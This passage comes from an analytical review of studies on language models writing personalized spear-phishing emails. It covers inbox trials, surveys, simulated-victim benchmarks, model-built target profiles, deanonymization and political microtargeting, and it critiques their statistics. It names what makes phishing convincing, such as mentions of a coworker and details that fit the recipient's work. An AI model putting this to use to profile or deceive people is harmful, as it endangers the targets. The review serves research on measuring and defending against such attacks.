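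Errors could also explain the drop, since Francia and colleagues found that incorrect or vague details made people suspicious. Czybik and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes blended people with similar names, which would tend to make profiles longer. Either blending or invented material would fit the low similarity between long profiles and their sources. Unlike Heiding and colleagues and Maroni, Czybik and colleagues did not report how many profiles were accurate, so it is unknown whether long profiles contained more mistakes.

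The rival explanation is that people with long profiles are less likely to click on any phishing email. Many are presumably professors and other senior researchers, who may be more wary of phishing or answer less of their email. Czybik and colleagues mention this possibility but think the evidence for it is weak, because click rates on generic emails did not differ significantly between the groups.

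The trial has too little data to rule out that people with long profiles also click on generic emails half as often as others. Only 32 people with public data clicked on a generic email. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about 0.9 times as often as the others, but the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.9, which includes the ratio of 0.5 seen with personalized emails. Detecting a drop in click rate from 6% to 3% would take about 750 people per group, and the trial had 183 with long profiles.

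Senior academics might also be skeptical of these particular emails. They get many real invitations to conferences and collaborations, and a lot of spam imitating them, so they may have learned to ignore such messages while responding to password requests as everyone else does. If so, the groups would respond alike to generic emails on other subjects, no matter how many people received them.

Both explanations could be partly right, and I would not put much weight on either. To tell them apart, researchers could take people with plenty of public data and give the model a short profile for a random half and a long profile for the rest. If the short profiles did better, the problem would be how the models handle the data. The trial is good evidence that collecting more data did not help these models, but it doesn't show that a detailed public record protects anyone.

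### What the human-written emails add

The human's emails had a click rate of 24.2%, 2.3 times the models' rate. The interval for the human's rate is wide (17% to 34%) because only 99 of the human's emails were delivered, but it lies entirely above the models' interval of 9.4% to 11.5%.

This comparison is better controlled than the one with generic emails. The researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from the people with public data, and the human used the same senders, which led to similar topics. Czybik and colleagues say the human had exactly the same information as the models. But the human read the websites directly, while the model that wrote the emails received only a profile that other models had condensed from the search results.

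Among people with public data, the models' personalized emails did 4.5 points better than generic ones, and the human's did 18 points better. If the generic emails are a fair baseline, the models gained about a quarter as much as a skilled person did from the same sources in seven minutes. A shortage of public information therefore probably wasn't what limited the models' performance.

The models may have done worse than the expert at profiling, at writing, or at both. After reading the emails, Czybik and colleagues concluded that the quality of the profiles was the main weakness. ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models in a small informal test with volunteers, though they give no figures for it. A phishing expert may also write more tempting emails, with or without a profile, and have a better sense of what a German academic would find normal. The trial had no group in which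 the same expert wrote a generic invitation from one of the invented senders, so it can't show how much of the 18 points came from using the data well.

Heiding and colleagues found no such gap, but they used larger commercial models and their experts did not write to each person individually. The two results are compatible if small models do worse than large ones, if researching each recipient helps a human writer, or both.

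Czybik and colleagues treat the human's click rate as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, but I don't see why it would be. The human had two minutes to write each email, and a better model could read more than five pages and draft more carefully in less time. The rate is more useful as evidence that emails based on the same public pages could be at least twice as effective as the ones these models wrote.

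But the human's approach was much slower. Writing 100 emails took 11 hours and 40 minutes, or about 29 minutes of expert work per click. The models' emails cost about 30 cents per click.

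## Phishing tests that give the model a ready-made profile

Poor research on the target is one possible reason the models at TU Braunschweig did worse than the human expert. Giving the model a profile removes that problem and lets the experimenters control how many facts the model has. These tests are usually less realistic, though, because people who have just filled in a form about their job know why an email mentions it.

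Francia and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of this kind, keeping the writer the same and varying the information. In an earlier pilot, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked volunteers to rank personalized text messages written by GPT-4 and by humans.

### Four levels of workplace detail

The 180 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. After they entered their workplace details, GPT-4o wrote two emails for each of them at each of four levels, so nearly everyone saw eight, in random order. They rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and chose whether to open the link, investigate further, delete the email or report it. They knew that the emails were simulated and that an AI had written them.

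| Details available to the model | Convincingness | Difference from level 1 | Would open the link | Odds ratio against level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer | 56.6 | | 31.9% | |
| 2. Also name and job title | 59.5 | 2.9 (−0.6 to 6.4) | 36.4% | 1.41 (0.94 to 2.11) |
| 3. Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 4.1 (0.6 to 7.6) | 36.3% | 1.39 (0.92 to 2.08) |
| 4. Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 7.6 (4.1 to 11.1) | 43.0% | 2.29 (1.52 to 3.43) |

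Brackets show 95% intervals. More detail clearly helped overall, but the effect was small: the 7.6-point rise is about a quarter of the ratings' standard deviation of about 30 points. Click intention rose by 11 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 18, assuming the ratings are independent.

Francia and colleagues also fitted a straight line through the four levels and estimated that each level added 2.4 points of convincingness and raised the odds of stated clicking by 28%. But the steps were uneven. Adding the participant's responsibilities did not change click intention, while adding the coworker and the project multiplied the odds by about 1.65 (2.29 divided by 1.39). If that comparison is as precise as the published ones, its interval is about 1.1 to 2.5.

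The odds ratio of 2.29 exceeds the 1.6 implied by the raw percentages because it describes the change in each participant's own odds, while the percentages are averages across participants. As an invented example, suppose half of the participants would open 5% of the level 1 emails and the other half 59%, for an average of 32%. Multiplying everybody's odds by 2.29 raises the two rates to 11% and 77%, and the average to 44%. The odds ratio between the two averages is only about 1.65.

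More detail also changed what the other participants said they would do. Among responses other than choosing the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. As a share of all responses, reporting fell from about 25% to 16%. A trial that counts only clicks would miss these changes. The drop in reporting could matter in a workplace, where one report may protect everyone else who got a similar email.

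These percentages don't predict real click rates. Participants said they would open about a third of even the least detailed emails, whereas about 10% of the personalized emails delivered at TU Braunschweig drew a click. The survey made participants read every email, but people probably ignore most phishing. On the other hand, participants had just answered questions about phishing, which may have made them warier than usual.

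The differences between levels are more trustworthy, because every participant judged all four under the same conditions, but they could also be distorted. In a real inbox, a coworker's name in an email suggests that the sender knows the office. The survey's participants had typed in that name themselves a few minutes earlier, so it wasn't evidence of such knowledge, and the survey may understate its effect. Seeing the emails together could instead exaggerate the effect of personalization, because someone who has just read an email about their own project may mark down a bland one they would otherwise have accepted. It isn't clear which distortion is larger.

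### The coworker and the shared project

The model got the coworker's name and the project at the same level, so the design can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of the choice of sender, which Francia and colleagues left to the model.

Two of the researchers later sorted the emails by sender. Participants would have opened 31.0% of those from a department or organization, 35.1% of those from a named person, and 47.3% of those in which a named person also mentioned the participant's coworker. No email posed as the coworker. All 300 emails in the last group came from level 4, the only level at which the model was given a coworker's name, so Francia and colleagues report the difference without claiming that mentioning the coworker caused it.

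Their percentages do allow a comparison within level 4. Participants would have opened 154 of its 358 emails (43.0%). Of those 154, 142 were among the 300 emails in which a named person mentioned the coworker. The other 12 were among the remaining 58, a rate of 21% (interval 12% to 33%), which is lower than the 31.9% for the emails with the least detail. The 58 emails were also rated less convincing, averaging about 57, practically the same as level 1, compared with 65.7 for the 300.

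The whole advantage of level 4 therefore comes from emails in which a named person mentioned a coworker. This suggests that coworker references help but doesn't test it, because the model picked a sender to suit each story, and the stories it used in emails from departments may have been weaker for other reasons. For example, an email from an IT office about somebody's small joint project might seem odd. A proper test would keep the story fixed and randomly assign the sender and the coworker's name.

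How easily an attacker could get such details depends on the target's job. Academics list their coauthors and projects publicly, but a shop manager's closest colleague may not appear online at all. The survey's clearest result therefore depends on information that attackers may often be unable to find. Names and job titles are usually easier to find, but they had no clear effect.

### Details have to fit the recipient's work

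Participants also explained what was and wasn't convincing about the emails they had rated highest and lowest. The researchers sorted 701 usable answers by theme. Personal details came up in 61% of the answers about what made an email convincing, but also in 31% of those about what made it less convincing. Of the 329 comments on personal details, 220 were favorable and 109 unfavorable.

The favorable comments were mostly from participants who recognized their own work in the email. One whose job involved a lot of scheduling found an email about scheduling hard to dismiss, and others mentioned a project they were working on. The unfavorable comments were often about mistakes. One participant got an email about lesson plans but didn't use them, and another read about an events team that did not exist at their workplace. Vague references to a conference or an unexplained purpose also put people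 off.

The participants had written the profiles themselves, so these mistakes came from the model, which either added things that the profile did not contain or guessed, for example, what someone with a given job title does. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in emails based on Instagram posts, in which the model had invented most of the specific names. So an accurate profile doesn't guarantee an accurate email, and experiments in which a model does its own research have this source of error as well as the risk of profiling the wrong person.

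A second kind of mismatch was between the emails and how participants' workplaces communicate. Of 62 comments on the channel, 58 were unfavorable. Participants said that a shared document would normally reach them through Microsoft Teams, or that somebody would phone about a serious problem. Comments on the requested action were also mostly unfavorable (123 of 161), especially where the email asked for a password or a check of credentials. The profiles covered who the participants were and what they did, but not these workplace practices, so more facts of the same kind would not have helped.

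Francia and colleagues conclude that personalization works by fitting the recipient's work context, not simply by adding more details. That would explain why including the participants' responsibilities did not increase click intention, since what the model writes from each extra detail may or may not match the job. The conclusion is also consistent with the comments on the emails, where personal details came up nearly as often for the lowest-rated emails (45%) as for the highest-rated ones (48%).

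The comments can't show how much any mismatch reduces clicking. Participants had to give a reason against even the most convincing email, so some of the complaints exist only because an answer was required. People also rarely remark on the channel unless it seems wrong, which would make email look worse than it is. And the reasons people give after rating an email may not be what swayed them.

### Human writers with more and less information

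Extra information had a larger effect in an experiment with human writers. The experiment used a laboratory game called SpearSim, which Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023) describe in *Personalized persuasion*. The full results are in Xu's dissertation, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning* (2023).

The students worked in groups of four. In each of the 28 groups, one student played an attacker, and the other three each took on a fictional office worker's identity and dealt with that person's emails, most of which were real messages from the Enron dataset. These three students thought the study was about how people manage email. The attacker adapted three phishing templates for each of the three targets, so the groups produced 252 attacks.

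Half of the attackers knew only basic facts about their targets: name, gender, location, birth date and education. The other half also had details of the target's family, bank, employer, position and coworkers. The targets suspected 44% of the attacks written with only the basic facts and 19% of those written with the longer profile.

Xu and colleagues summarize this as targets being 2.97 times more vulnerable, but 2.97 is an odds ratio, and its standard error implies an interval of about 1.2 to 7.2. If every attack that the target did not suspect counts as a success, the success rate was 56% with the shorter profile and 81% with the longer one, or about 1.45 times as many successes.

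Xu found no sign that emails drawing on more categories of information were more successful, although some combinations occurred in only six or eight emails. Including the target's name made no significant difference either, but emails that mentioned the employer drew about 16% more responses than those that did not.

Attackers with longer profiles seem to have gained mainly by choosing better people to impersonate. When writing about a bank account, attackers with basic facts often posed as a company or an automatic notification, while those with longer profiles more often posed as friends or colleagues. The odds of success were 26 times as high for emails from a supposed coworker as for those from a supposed company, though the interval is very wide (about 5 to 150). When the analysis accounts for impersonation, the odds ratio for having the longer profile drops from 2.97 to about 2.0 and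 is no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if part of the benefit came from the choice of sender.

However, attackers mostly posed as friends or coworkers in emails about job applications, and targets fell for the job emails far more often than for emails about bank accounts. Some of the apparent benefit of posing as a coworker could therefore come from writing about jobs.

In both experiments, workplace relationships seem to be the useful part of a profile, and the recipient's name has no clear effect. But there are good reasons not to apply SpearSim's effect size to language models. Its student attackers made an average of 167 more edits per email when they had longer profiles, and emails with more edits did better. Having more material may have encouraged the students to try harder, an effect that is unlikely with a model.

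SpearSim's targets were also role-playing. After half an hour of pretending to be Enron employees, they knew their coworkers' names but not how those coworkers wrote, what they would normally ask for or whether they would send an email at all. Participants in the survey by Francia and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to reject emails. SpearSim's targets couldn't, and they had no real accounts to lose, so the experiment probably made impersonation too easy.

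### Tests with no human recipients

In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, one of the best-known studies of AI spear phishing, Hazell (2023) collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019 and had GPT-3.5 condense the pages into biographies. Hazell then had OpenAI's models use the biographies to write individual emails to more than 600 members, for less than a cent each, but did not send any of them.

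The result was important in 2023 because it showed that a personalized email no longer had to cost more to write than a generic one. Hazell argued that criminals would no longer need to reserve tailored attacks for the richest or most powerful targets, and the later inbox trials support this, with costs of a few cents per person. However, the study's only evidence that the emails would work is Hazell's own reading of samples. Hazell judged that GPT-4's emails were clearly better than GPT-3's, though parts of them were exaggerated or contrived. Members of Parliament are also unusually easy to profile, since each has a public biography that volunteers keep up to date.

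Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues took a more systematic approach and scored their emails on eight qualities that earlier research had linked to successful phishing, including persuasiveness, natural language and emotional manipulation. Such scores can show that one model writes more fluently than another. They are much less useful for measuring the effect of personalization, because two of the eight qualities are personalization itself and relevance to the user's data. An email with more personal detail scores higher on these two even if recipients would be no more likely to click on it.

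### Simulated victims

A third option is to have another model respond to the messages. The spear-phishing test in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, which Meta developed for its Llama 3 models, is a common reference point for this approach. The model under test receives an invented profile of the victim and a goal, such as getting the victim to open a harmful attachment or reveal company information. It uses the profile to pursue that goal over several turns of conversation. Another model plays the victim, and a judge model scores the attempt. Meta ran 250 cases for each of five models.

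To check the automated judge, four people rated each model's attempts in the same 10 cases, without knowing which model produced them. On a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), they gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The human and automated scores had a correlation of 0.89.

This correlation offers limited reassurance. If it covers all 50 rated conversations, its confidence interval is about 0.81 to 0.94. If it covers only the five models' averages, the interval is 0.04 to 0.99. More importantly, the human raters assessed how persuasive the attacker was in completed conversations. They could confirm that the judge scores persuasiveness roughly as people do, but not that a person in the victim's place would have replied or complied as the simulated victim did. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* lists this as a limitation.

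*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical paper on the same models, reports that Llama 3 70B succeeded in 24% of its phishing attempts and the much larger Llama 3 405B in only 14%. If each rate comes from 250 cases, the 10-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points, so it is probably not due to chance. But Llama 3 70B also played the victim and the judge, so it may have scored higher because it is more receptive to arguments in its own style, not because it is the better phisher. Using another company's model as the victim and judge would help to distinguish these explanations, and testing on human victims would do so more convincingly.

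The test also has no condition in which the attacker lacks a profile, so it can't measure the personalization effect. The simulations are cheap, so that condition would be easy to add, but it would still measure the effect on a simulated victim. The victim's job exists only in the text that describes it, so the victim can't detect that an email gets its daily routine wrong unless its own model happens to generate a routine that conflicts with the email. The test therefore leaves out the main way Francia and colleagues saw personalization fail.

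Some later simulations vary the victim instead. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), the attacking model poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency and tries to extract information from a victim with assigned personality traits. The word "personalized" in the title can mislead, because the attack goal specifies only the role and the information to extract. Varying the victim's traits shows which personalities a model portrays as gullible, but not what an attacker would gain from knowing a target's personality.

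*Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) evolves phishing attacks in a simulation using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most successful attacks. The simulation ends when the victim clicks, so it doesn't cover whether they would then enter a password. The genetic algorithm also magnifies any difference between simulated and real people, because it selects the attacks that work best on the simulated victims.

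*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) simulates an email network in which a language model plays the recipients, and compares several kinds of attack with and without background context. With a single attacker and randomly chosen targets, context raised the success rate of attacks that impersonated an authority from 15% to 45%, but made little difference to attacks that tried to deliver malware (55% without context and 53% with it). With top-ranked targets, however, context doubled the malware success rate from 42% to 84%.

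Judging by the fractions, each rate seems to rest on only about 20 attempts. With that few, the 30-point rise for authority impersonation has an interval of about 2 to 53 points. Login credential theft never succeeded with a single attacker, with or without context. Real people do give away their passwords, so this zero probably reflects how the model plays the recipient more than how dangerous such emails are. If a simulated recipient always refuses one kind of request, the simulation can't show whether personalizing that request helps.

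Simulated victims are still useful for comparing models quickly, or for noticing that a new model is much more persuasive than its predecessor under identical conditions. To estimate click rates from their responses, researchers would need to send the same messages to real people and check that the two sets of results correlate. A correlation between human and automated ratings of the attacker, such as Meta's, does not show that simulated and real victims respond similarly.

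AI developers have also published tests of whether their models will help with social engineering, the broader category of manipulation that includes phishing. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) includes social engineering attacks among the serious crimes in its refusal test. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives refusal rates for social engineering of 100.0% for Muse Spark Contemplating, 99.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 99.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 86.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For capability, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation alongside those for weapons and cybersecurity. A refusal rate can show how often a model agrees to write a phishing email, but a model that refuses 99% of such requests might still write very effective emails for the other 1%, with or without a profile.

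## Tests of how accurately models build a profile

A model that has to build its own profile of a target can pick the wrong person, collect false statements about the right one, or guess wrongly about something the person never said. Researchers have mostly tested identification, fact collection, and inference separately.

| Task | Measure |
|---|---|
| Finding the right person | Precision: the share of the model's identifications that are correct. Recall: the share of findable people it identifies correctly |
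| Extracting true facts | Factual accuracy: the share of collected facts that are true of the target |
| Inferring unstated attributes | Attribute accuracy: the share of guesses that match the right answer |

### Finding the right person

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a set of anonymous posts. This is harder than starting from a name or an email address, but phishing software also has to determine whether two web pages are about the same person, especially when the target has a common name.

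The researchers needed people whose identity they already knew, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the users' profiles and gave a model with web search a summary of the rest. The model identified 226 people correctly, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90%.

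They ran the same kind of test on three smaller groups:

| Group | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users who had posted their LinkedIn page for résumé advice | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed about their use of AI | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337, one short of the total. The precision figures for the small groups are very rough, with a 95% interval of 49% to 88% for the academic forums. The scientists were also truly anonymous, so the researchers had to judge whether each match was right.

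Many people in the résumé group revealed little, writing about general software topics without naming employers or projects, and the model usually gave no answer instead of a wrong one. Another test measured the effect of how much people reveal more directly, by matching 9,781 Reddit users' comments in a large film forum to the same people's comments in smaller ones. With its confidence threshold set to give 90% precision, the model matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

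A phisher usually knows the target's name and wants more material. The closest test to this started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The best method found 45% of them at 99% precision. A phisher may therefore be able to get more material on someone who posts under a pseudonym than a search for their name would find, although everyone in this test had linked the two accounts themselves.

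### Extracting true facts

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models only a university's name and had them collect contact details for its computer science professors. The test covered ten top-ranked universities, and human annotators checked the answers against the web. GPT-4o found 570 professors, with correct email addresses for 95.9% of them, offices for 91.2%, personal web pages for 77.7% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 612 professors and did about as well on email addresses (94.6%) but worse on phone numbers (62.4%). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task.

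The 95.9% is the share of professors for whom at least one of five answers was right, though the abstract calls it "precision". If the five answers were independent, a model that was right 47% of the time would reach the same figure. Repeated answers to one question tend to agree, so the accuracy of a single answer is probably much higher than 47%. Still, an attacker who got five different phone numbers would not know which one to use.

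Kim and colleagues also had models look for the students of 50 of these professors, because students often publish less about themselves than professors do. Models that could only read search results did badly. Models that could also open web pages listed the students with precision and recall above 90%. However, the answer key came from the professors' own web pages, so all of these students were already on a public list.

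Contact details usually appear on official pages in a standard form. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested much broader profiles, including career history, relationships and habits. They started from the name and main affiliation of 30 researchers, all first authors of papers at a computer science conference, who had consented. Human reviewers checked every fact. The same 30 people produced very different results depending on the system:

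| System | Facts per person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in the researchers' own software | 95.9 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 in the researchers' own software | 100.7 | 79% |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% |
| Perplexity's research mode | 5.4 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and reasoning | 16.9 | 4% |
| Meta AI's research mode | 18.1 | 1% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% |

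Gemini 2.5 Pro appears twice, with accuracies of 4% and 93%, so profile accuracy is hard to predict from the model alone. The surrounding software seems to matter at least as much as the model.

Chen and colleagues then profiled 30 volunteers with more varied occupations, who checked their own profiles. This is a better test of accuracy, because people know facts about themselves that no reviewer could confirm online. The GPT-4.1 version of the software found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of them. Chen and colleagues describe these results as slightly more conservative than the first set, but the same model was only 79% accurate on the academics. The volunteers may have been more lenient than the reviewers, or the facts may have been easier to get right.

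If accuracy is 92.3% and errors are independent, an email that uses three facts has about a 79% chance of containing no errors. The errors probably aren't independent, because a model that mistakes one person for another gets many facts wrong at once. An average of 92.3% could mean that every profile has a few mistakes, or that most are nearly perfect and a few describe the wrong person.

The accuracy figure also doesn't account for facts the software missed, and even a profile with 68 facts may lack the one an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues could not measure recall because they had no complete list of the public facts about each person.

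### Inferring unstated attributes

The best-known test of inference, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, location, occupation and income. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86%, age 78% and income 63%.

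The researchers read the comments and recorded what they could infer about the users, but didn't check the answers with them. They scored the models only on inferences they were at least "quite certain" about. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, who may have been misled by the same clues as the model.

This method also leaves out most of the hard cases. The researchers scored 1,066 attributes, or about two of the eight for each person. For the other six, the comments usually contained too little for a confident human guess, and nobody knows how often GPT-4 was right. The researchers also used only comments from forums where they expected people to reveal personal information.

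A further test used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, organizations and similar details from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. That is still surprisingly high, since the tool had removed every location it detected and GPT-4 had to rely on clues such as regional expressions. But the drop is large, and it was measured on people whose location a human reader could infer from the full text.

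Researchers later used the same kind of inference to personalize arguments in a persuasion trial on Reddit.

### Why these rates do not apply to a random target

To score a profile, researchers need to know the facts about the person, which are easiest to establish for people with a lot of public information. Professors have staff pages, and the Hacker News users had published their own identities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that about half of their participants were scholars and call the exposure they found a potential upper bound. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a group of studies on automated collection did not cover non-English sources, encrypted platforms or deliberately manipulated content.

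People with little online lower recall, because the model can't find what isn't there. They can also lower precision. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simplified notation is

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

Here *π* is the share of targets who are findable, *R* is recall, and *W* is the share of findable targets for whom the model names the wrong person. *F* is the share of unfindable targets for whom it names anyone, which is always a mistake.

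In the Hacker News test, the model identified 67% of people correctly (*R*) and named the wrong person for 7% (*W*). Everyone in the test was findable, so it could not measure *F*, the share of unfindable people for whom the model names someone anyway. If *F* were 20%, precision would be 90% with everyone findable, 71% with half findable (about the share of employees with public data at TU Braunschweig), and 26% with one in ten findable.

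Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker should make no more wrong guesses on average internet users than on the study's test subjects, because the model can decline to answer. They support this with a different test on Reddit accounts, in which they estimated that precision could stay at 90% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But the method then found only about 9% of the accounts that had a match, so a cautious attacker can avoid most mistakes but will have profiles for far fewer people.

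The newest models named in these studies date from late 2025, and later ones may well make fewer errors. No model can find facts that a person has never made public, though a better one can infer more from the same public material.

### How wrong-person errors reduce clicks

In a hypothetical example, an attacker has 1,000 targets, 500 of whom are findable. The software finds the right person for 350 of the findable targets, picks the wrong person for 50 and gives up on 100. For the other 500 targets, it picks a wrong person for 100 and gives up on 400. The attacker sends a generic email whenever the software gives up.

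Suppose 20% of recipients click on an email based on their own profile, 12% click on a generic one and 4% click on one based on a stranger's profile.

| Result of the search | People | Click rate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person | 350 | 20% | 70 |
| Wrong person | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| No profile, generic email | 500 | 12% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 13.6% | 136 |

An experiment that used a correct profile for every target would measure a personalization effect of eight percentage points (20% minus 12%). The attacker in the example gains only 1.6 points over sending everyone the generic email, which would get 120 clicks.

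Most of the shortfall comes from people for whom the software found nothing, and the rest comes from the 150 people it confused with someone else. If the software had returned no profile for those 150 people, they would have produced 18 clicks instead of 6, and the total would have been 148. The errors therefore lost the attacker 12 of the 28 additional clicks that could have been gained.

With these click rates, an email based on a profile beats a generic one only if the profile has at least a 50% chance of being about the right person. This result depends heavily on the 4% figure, for which there is little evidence, as Maroni's trial had only five recipients with the wrong name. If people ignored wrong details and still clicked 12% of the time, the errors would carry no penalty.

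### True facts that do not help

A fact about a target can be correct without helping an attacker deceive them. An office phone number helps an attacker reach someone but doesn't show what they would believe, and an old job title may make an email less convincing. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), a framework for measuring what social media exposes about people, separates the question of how to collect and infer a profile's contents from whether the profile could support a credible deception.

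Chen and colleagues tested whether their profiles were useful for recommendations. GPT-4.1 produced job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles for each of the 30 volunteers, half with the profile and half without any information about them. The volunteers picked the ones they found more attractive, relevant or persuasive, without knowing which ones used the profile. Between 87% and 90% of their picks came from the half that used the profile, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the profiles helped the model guess what people would like. But the test did not separate relevance from persuasiveness, and a job suggestion can be relevant without persuading anyone to apply.

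Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of personalization on phishing. They asked 60 people to judge emails that a model had written using their email address, either with or without a web search. With search, the number who said they would click rose from 6 to 12 for GPT-4o and from 13 to 16 for Claude. The emails written without search were not fully generic, because a work address often reveals a name and an employer.

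Both increases are weak evidence. Because the same people judged both versions, the GPT-4o result is statistically significant only if everyone who would have clicked on the email written without search would also have clicked on the one written with it. The Claude result could not be significant no matter how the answers overlapped.

Results also differed between academics and non-academics. Depending on the type of email, nothing in it matched the details of up to 41% of non-academics, compared with at most 12% of academics. The percentages for each group imply that Claude's gain from search came entirely from academics, 8 of whom would have clicked without search and 11 with it. Among the 27 non-academics, the number was 5 either way. With GPT-4o, however, search increased the number who would have clicked by 3 in each group, so the samples are too small to establish that search helps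 only against people with a large public footprint.

When Claude wrote emails with access to search and an instruction to use a sender from outside the recipient's institution, 46.67% of participants said they would click. The abstract mistakenly presents this share as an increase, saying that the models "boosted" the click rate by 46.67%. Without the instruction about the sender, the share was 26.67%, so the instruction added 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for access to search.

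## Written messages matched to demographics or personality

Experiments on political messages and advertising mostly avoid profiling errors by using supplied profiles, with details such as age, politics or personality. A model uses some of these details to write a short tailored text, participants read it, and the researchers measure an opinion, a rating of the text or a decision about money. Unlike in a live debate, the reader can't reply, so the model gets no further clues about what might persuade them.

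### When tailoring can help

Salvi and colleagues note that microtargeting assumes different groups respond differently to the same message. In fact, it needs something stronger, which is that different messages work best for different groups. Suppose a campaign can use a cost argument or a fairness argument, and that each changes people's support for a policy by these (invented) numbers of points:

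| Audience | Cost argument | Fairness argument |
|---|---|---|
| A, younger half | 8 | 5 |
| A, older half | 4 | 2 |
| B, younger half | 8 | 4 |
| B, older half | 4 | 8 |

In audience A, younger people respond about twice as strongly as older people, but the cost argument works best for both. Sending it to everyone produces an average change of six points, and knowing people's ages can't improve on that. In audience B, sending either argument to everyone also produces an average change of six points, but sending the younger and older halves whichever argument works better for each raises the average to eight, so knowing people's ages adds two points.

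Having a profile would never make an ideal persuader less effective, because they could ignore it and send the best general message. If a model is less persuasive with a profile than without one, it must be using the profile badly.

Political messages may often persuade people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographics, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite several studies with this result. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to decide which message to show to whom. When all the messages were about the same issue, targeting made them about 70% more persuasive, although the advantage depended on the issue. The 70% is a relative gain, so it would add about two points to a three-point effect.

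One attribute was enough to get this advantage. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where researcher David Rand works, adding attributes such as ideology, age and moral values brought no further benefit. Rand told MIT News, "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works." This seems inconsistent with a 70% gain unless he meant microtargeting that combines many attributes. Machine learning can estimate which people respond to which message from data on their responses, whereas a language model given only a profile lacks that data.

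### Two comparisons that can give different answers

Researchers can compare a matched message with a generic one or with a mismatched one. Only the comparison with a generic message measures the personalization effect. In another invented example, the numbers are again points of attitude change:

| | Generic | Matched | Mismatched | Matched minus generic | Matched minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
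| Matching helps | 6 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Mismatching hurts | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

An experiment without a generic message would find a four-point advantage in both cases. In the second case, though, a campaign would gain nothing from perfect profiles.

The comparison with mismatched messages is still useful. If matched messages do better than mismatched ones, the model must have tailored them enough for readers to respond to the difference. The comparison also shows how much a wrong profile could weaken a message. If mismatched messages do worse than generic ones and matched messages do no better than generic ones, any error in the profiles makes tailoring less effective than sending everyone the generic message.

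### Demographic profiles and political opinions

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts tested all three kinds of message on 8,587 people in the United States. Participants reported their party, ideology and political engagement, along with seven demographic attributes, including age, religion and occupation. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each supporting one of four policy positions.

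The researchers randomly assigned 64% of participants to messages tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, 16% to a generic message, 10% to a message based on incorrect attributes, and 10% to no message. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support, compared with no message.

| Issue | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
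| China sanctions | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| NATO support | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, matched messages did 1.4 points worse than generic ones. The p-value of 0.226 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.9 points, which is compatible with no difference but not with a large average benefit from this kind of tailoring. Mismatched messages did significantly worse than generic ones, by about three points.

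The NATO results depend on the comparison. Matched messages did significantly better than mismatched ones, by 4.7 points, but significantly worse than generic ones, by 2.8 points. Without the generic message, the researchers would have concluded that tailoring worked very well on this issue.

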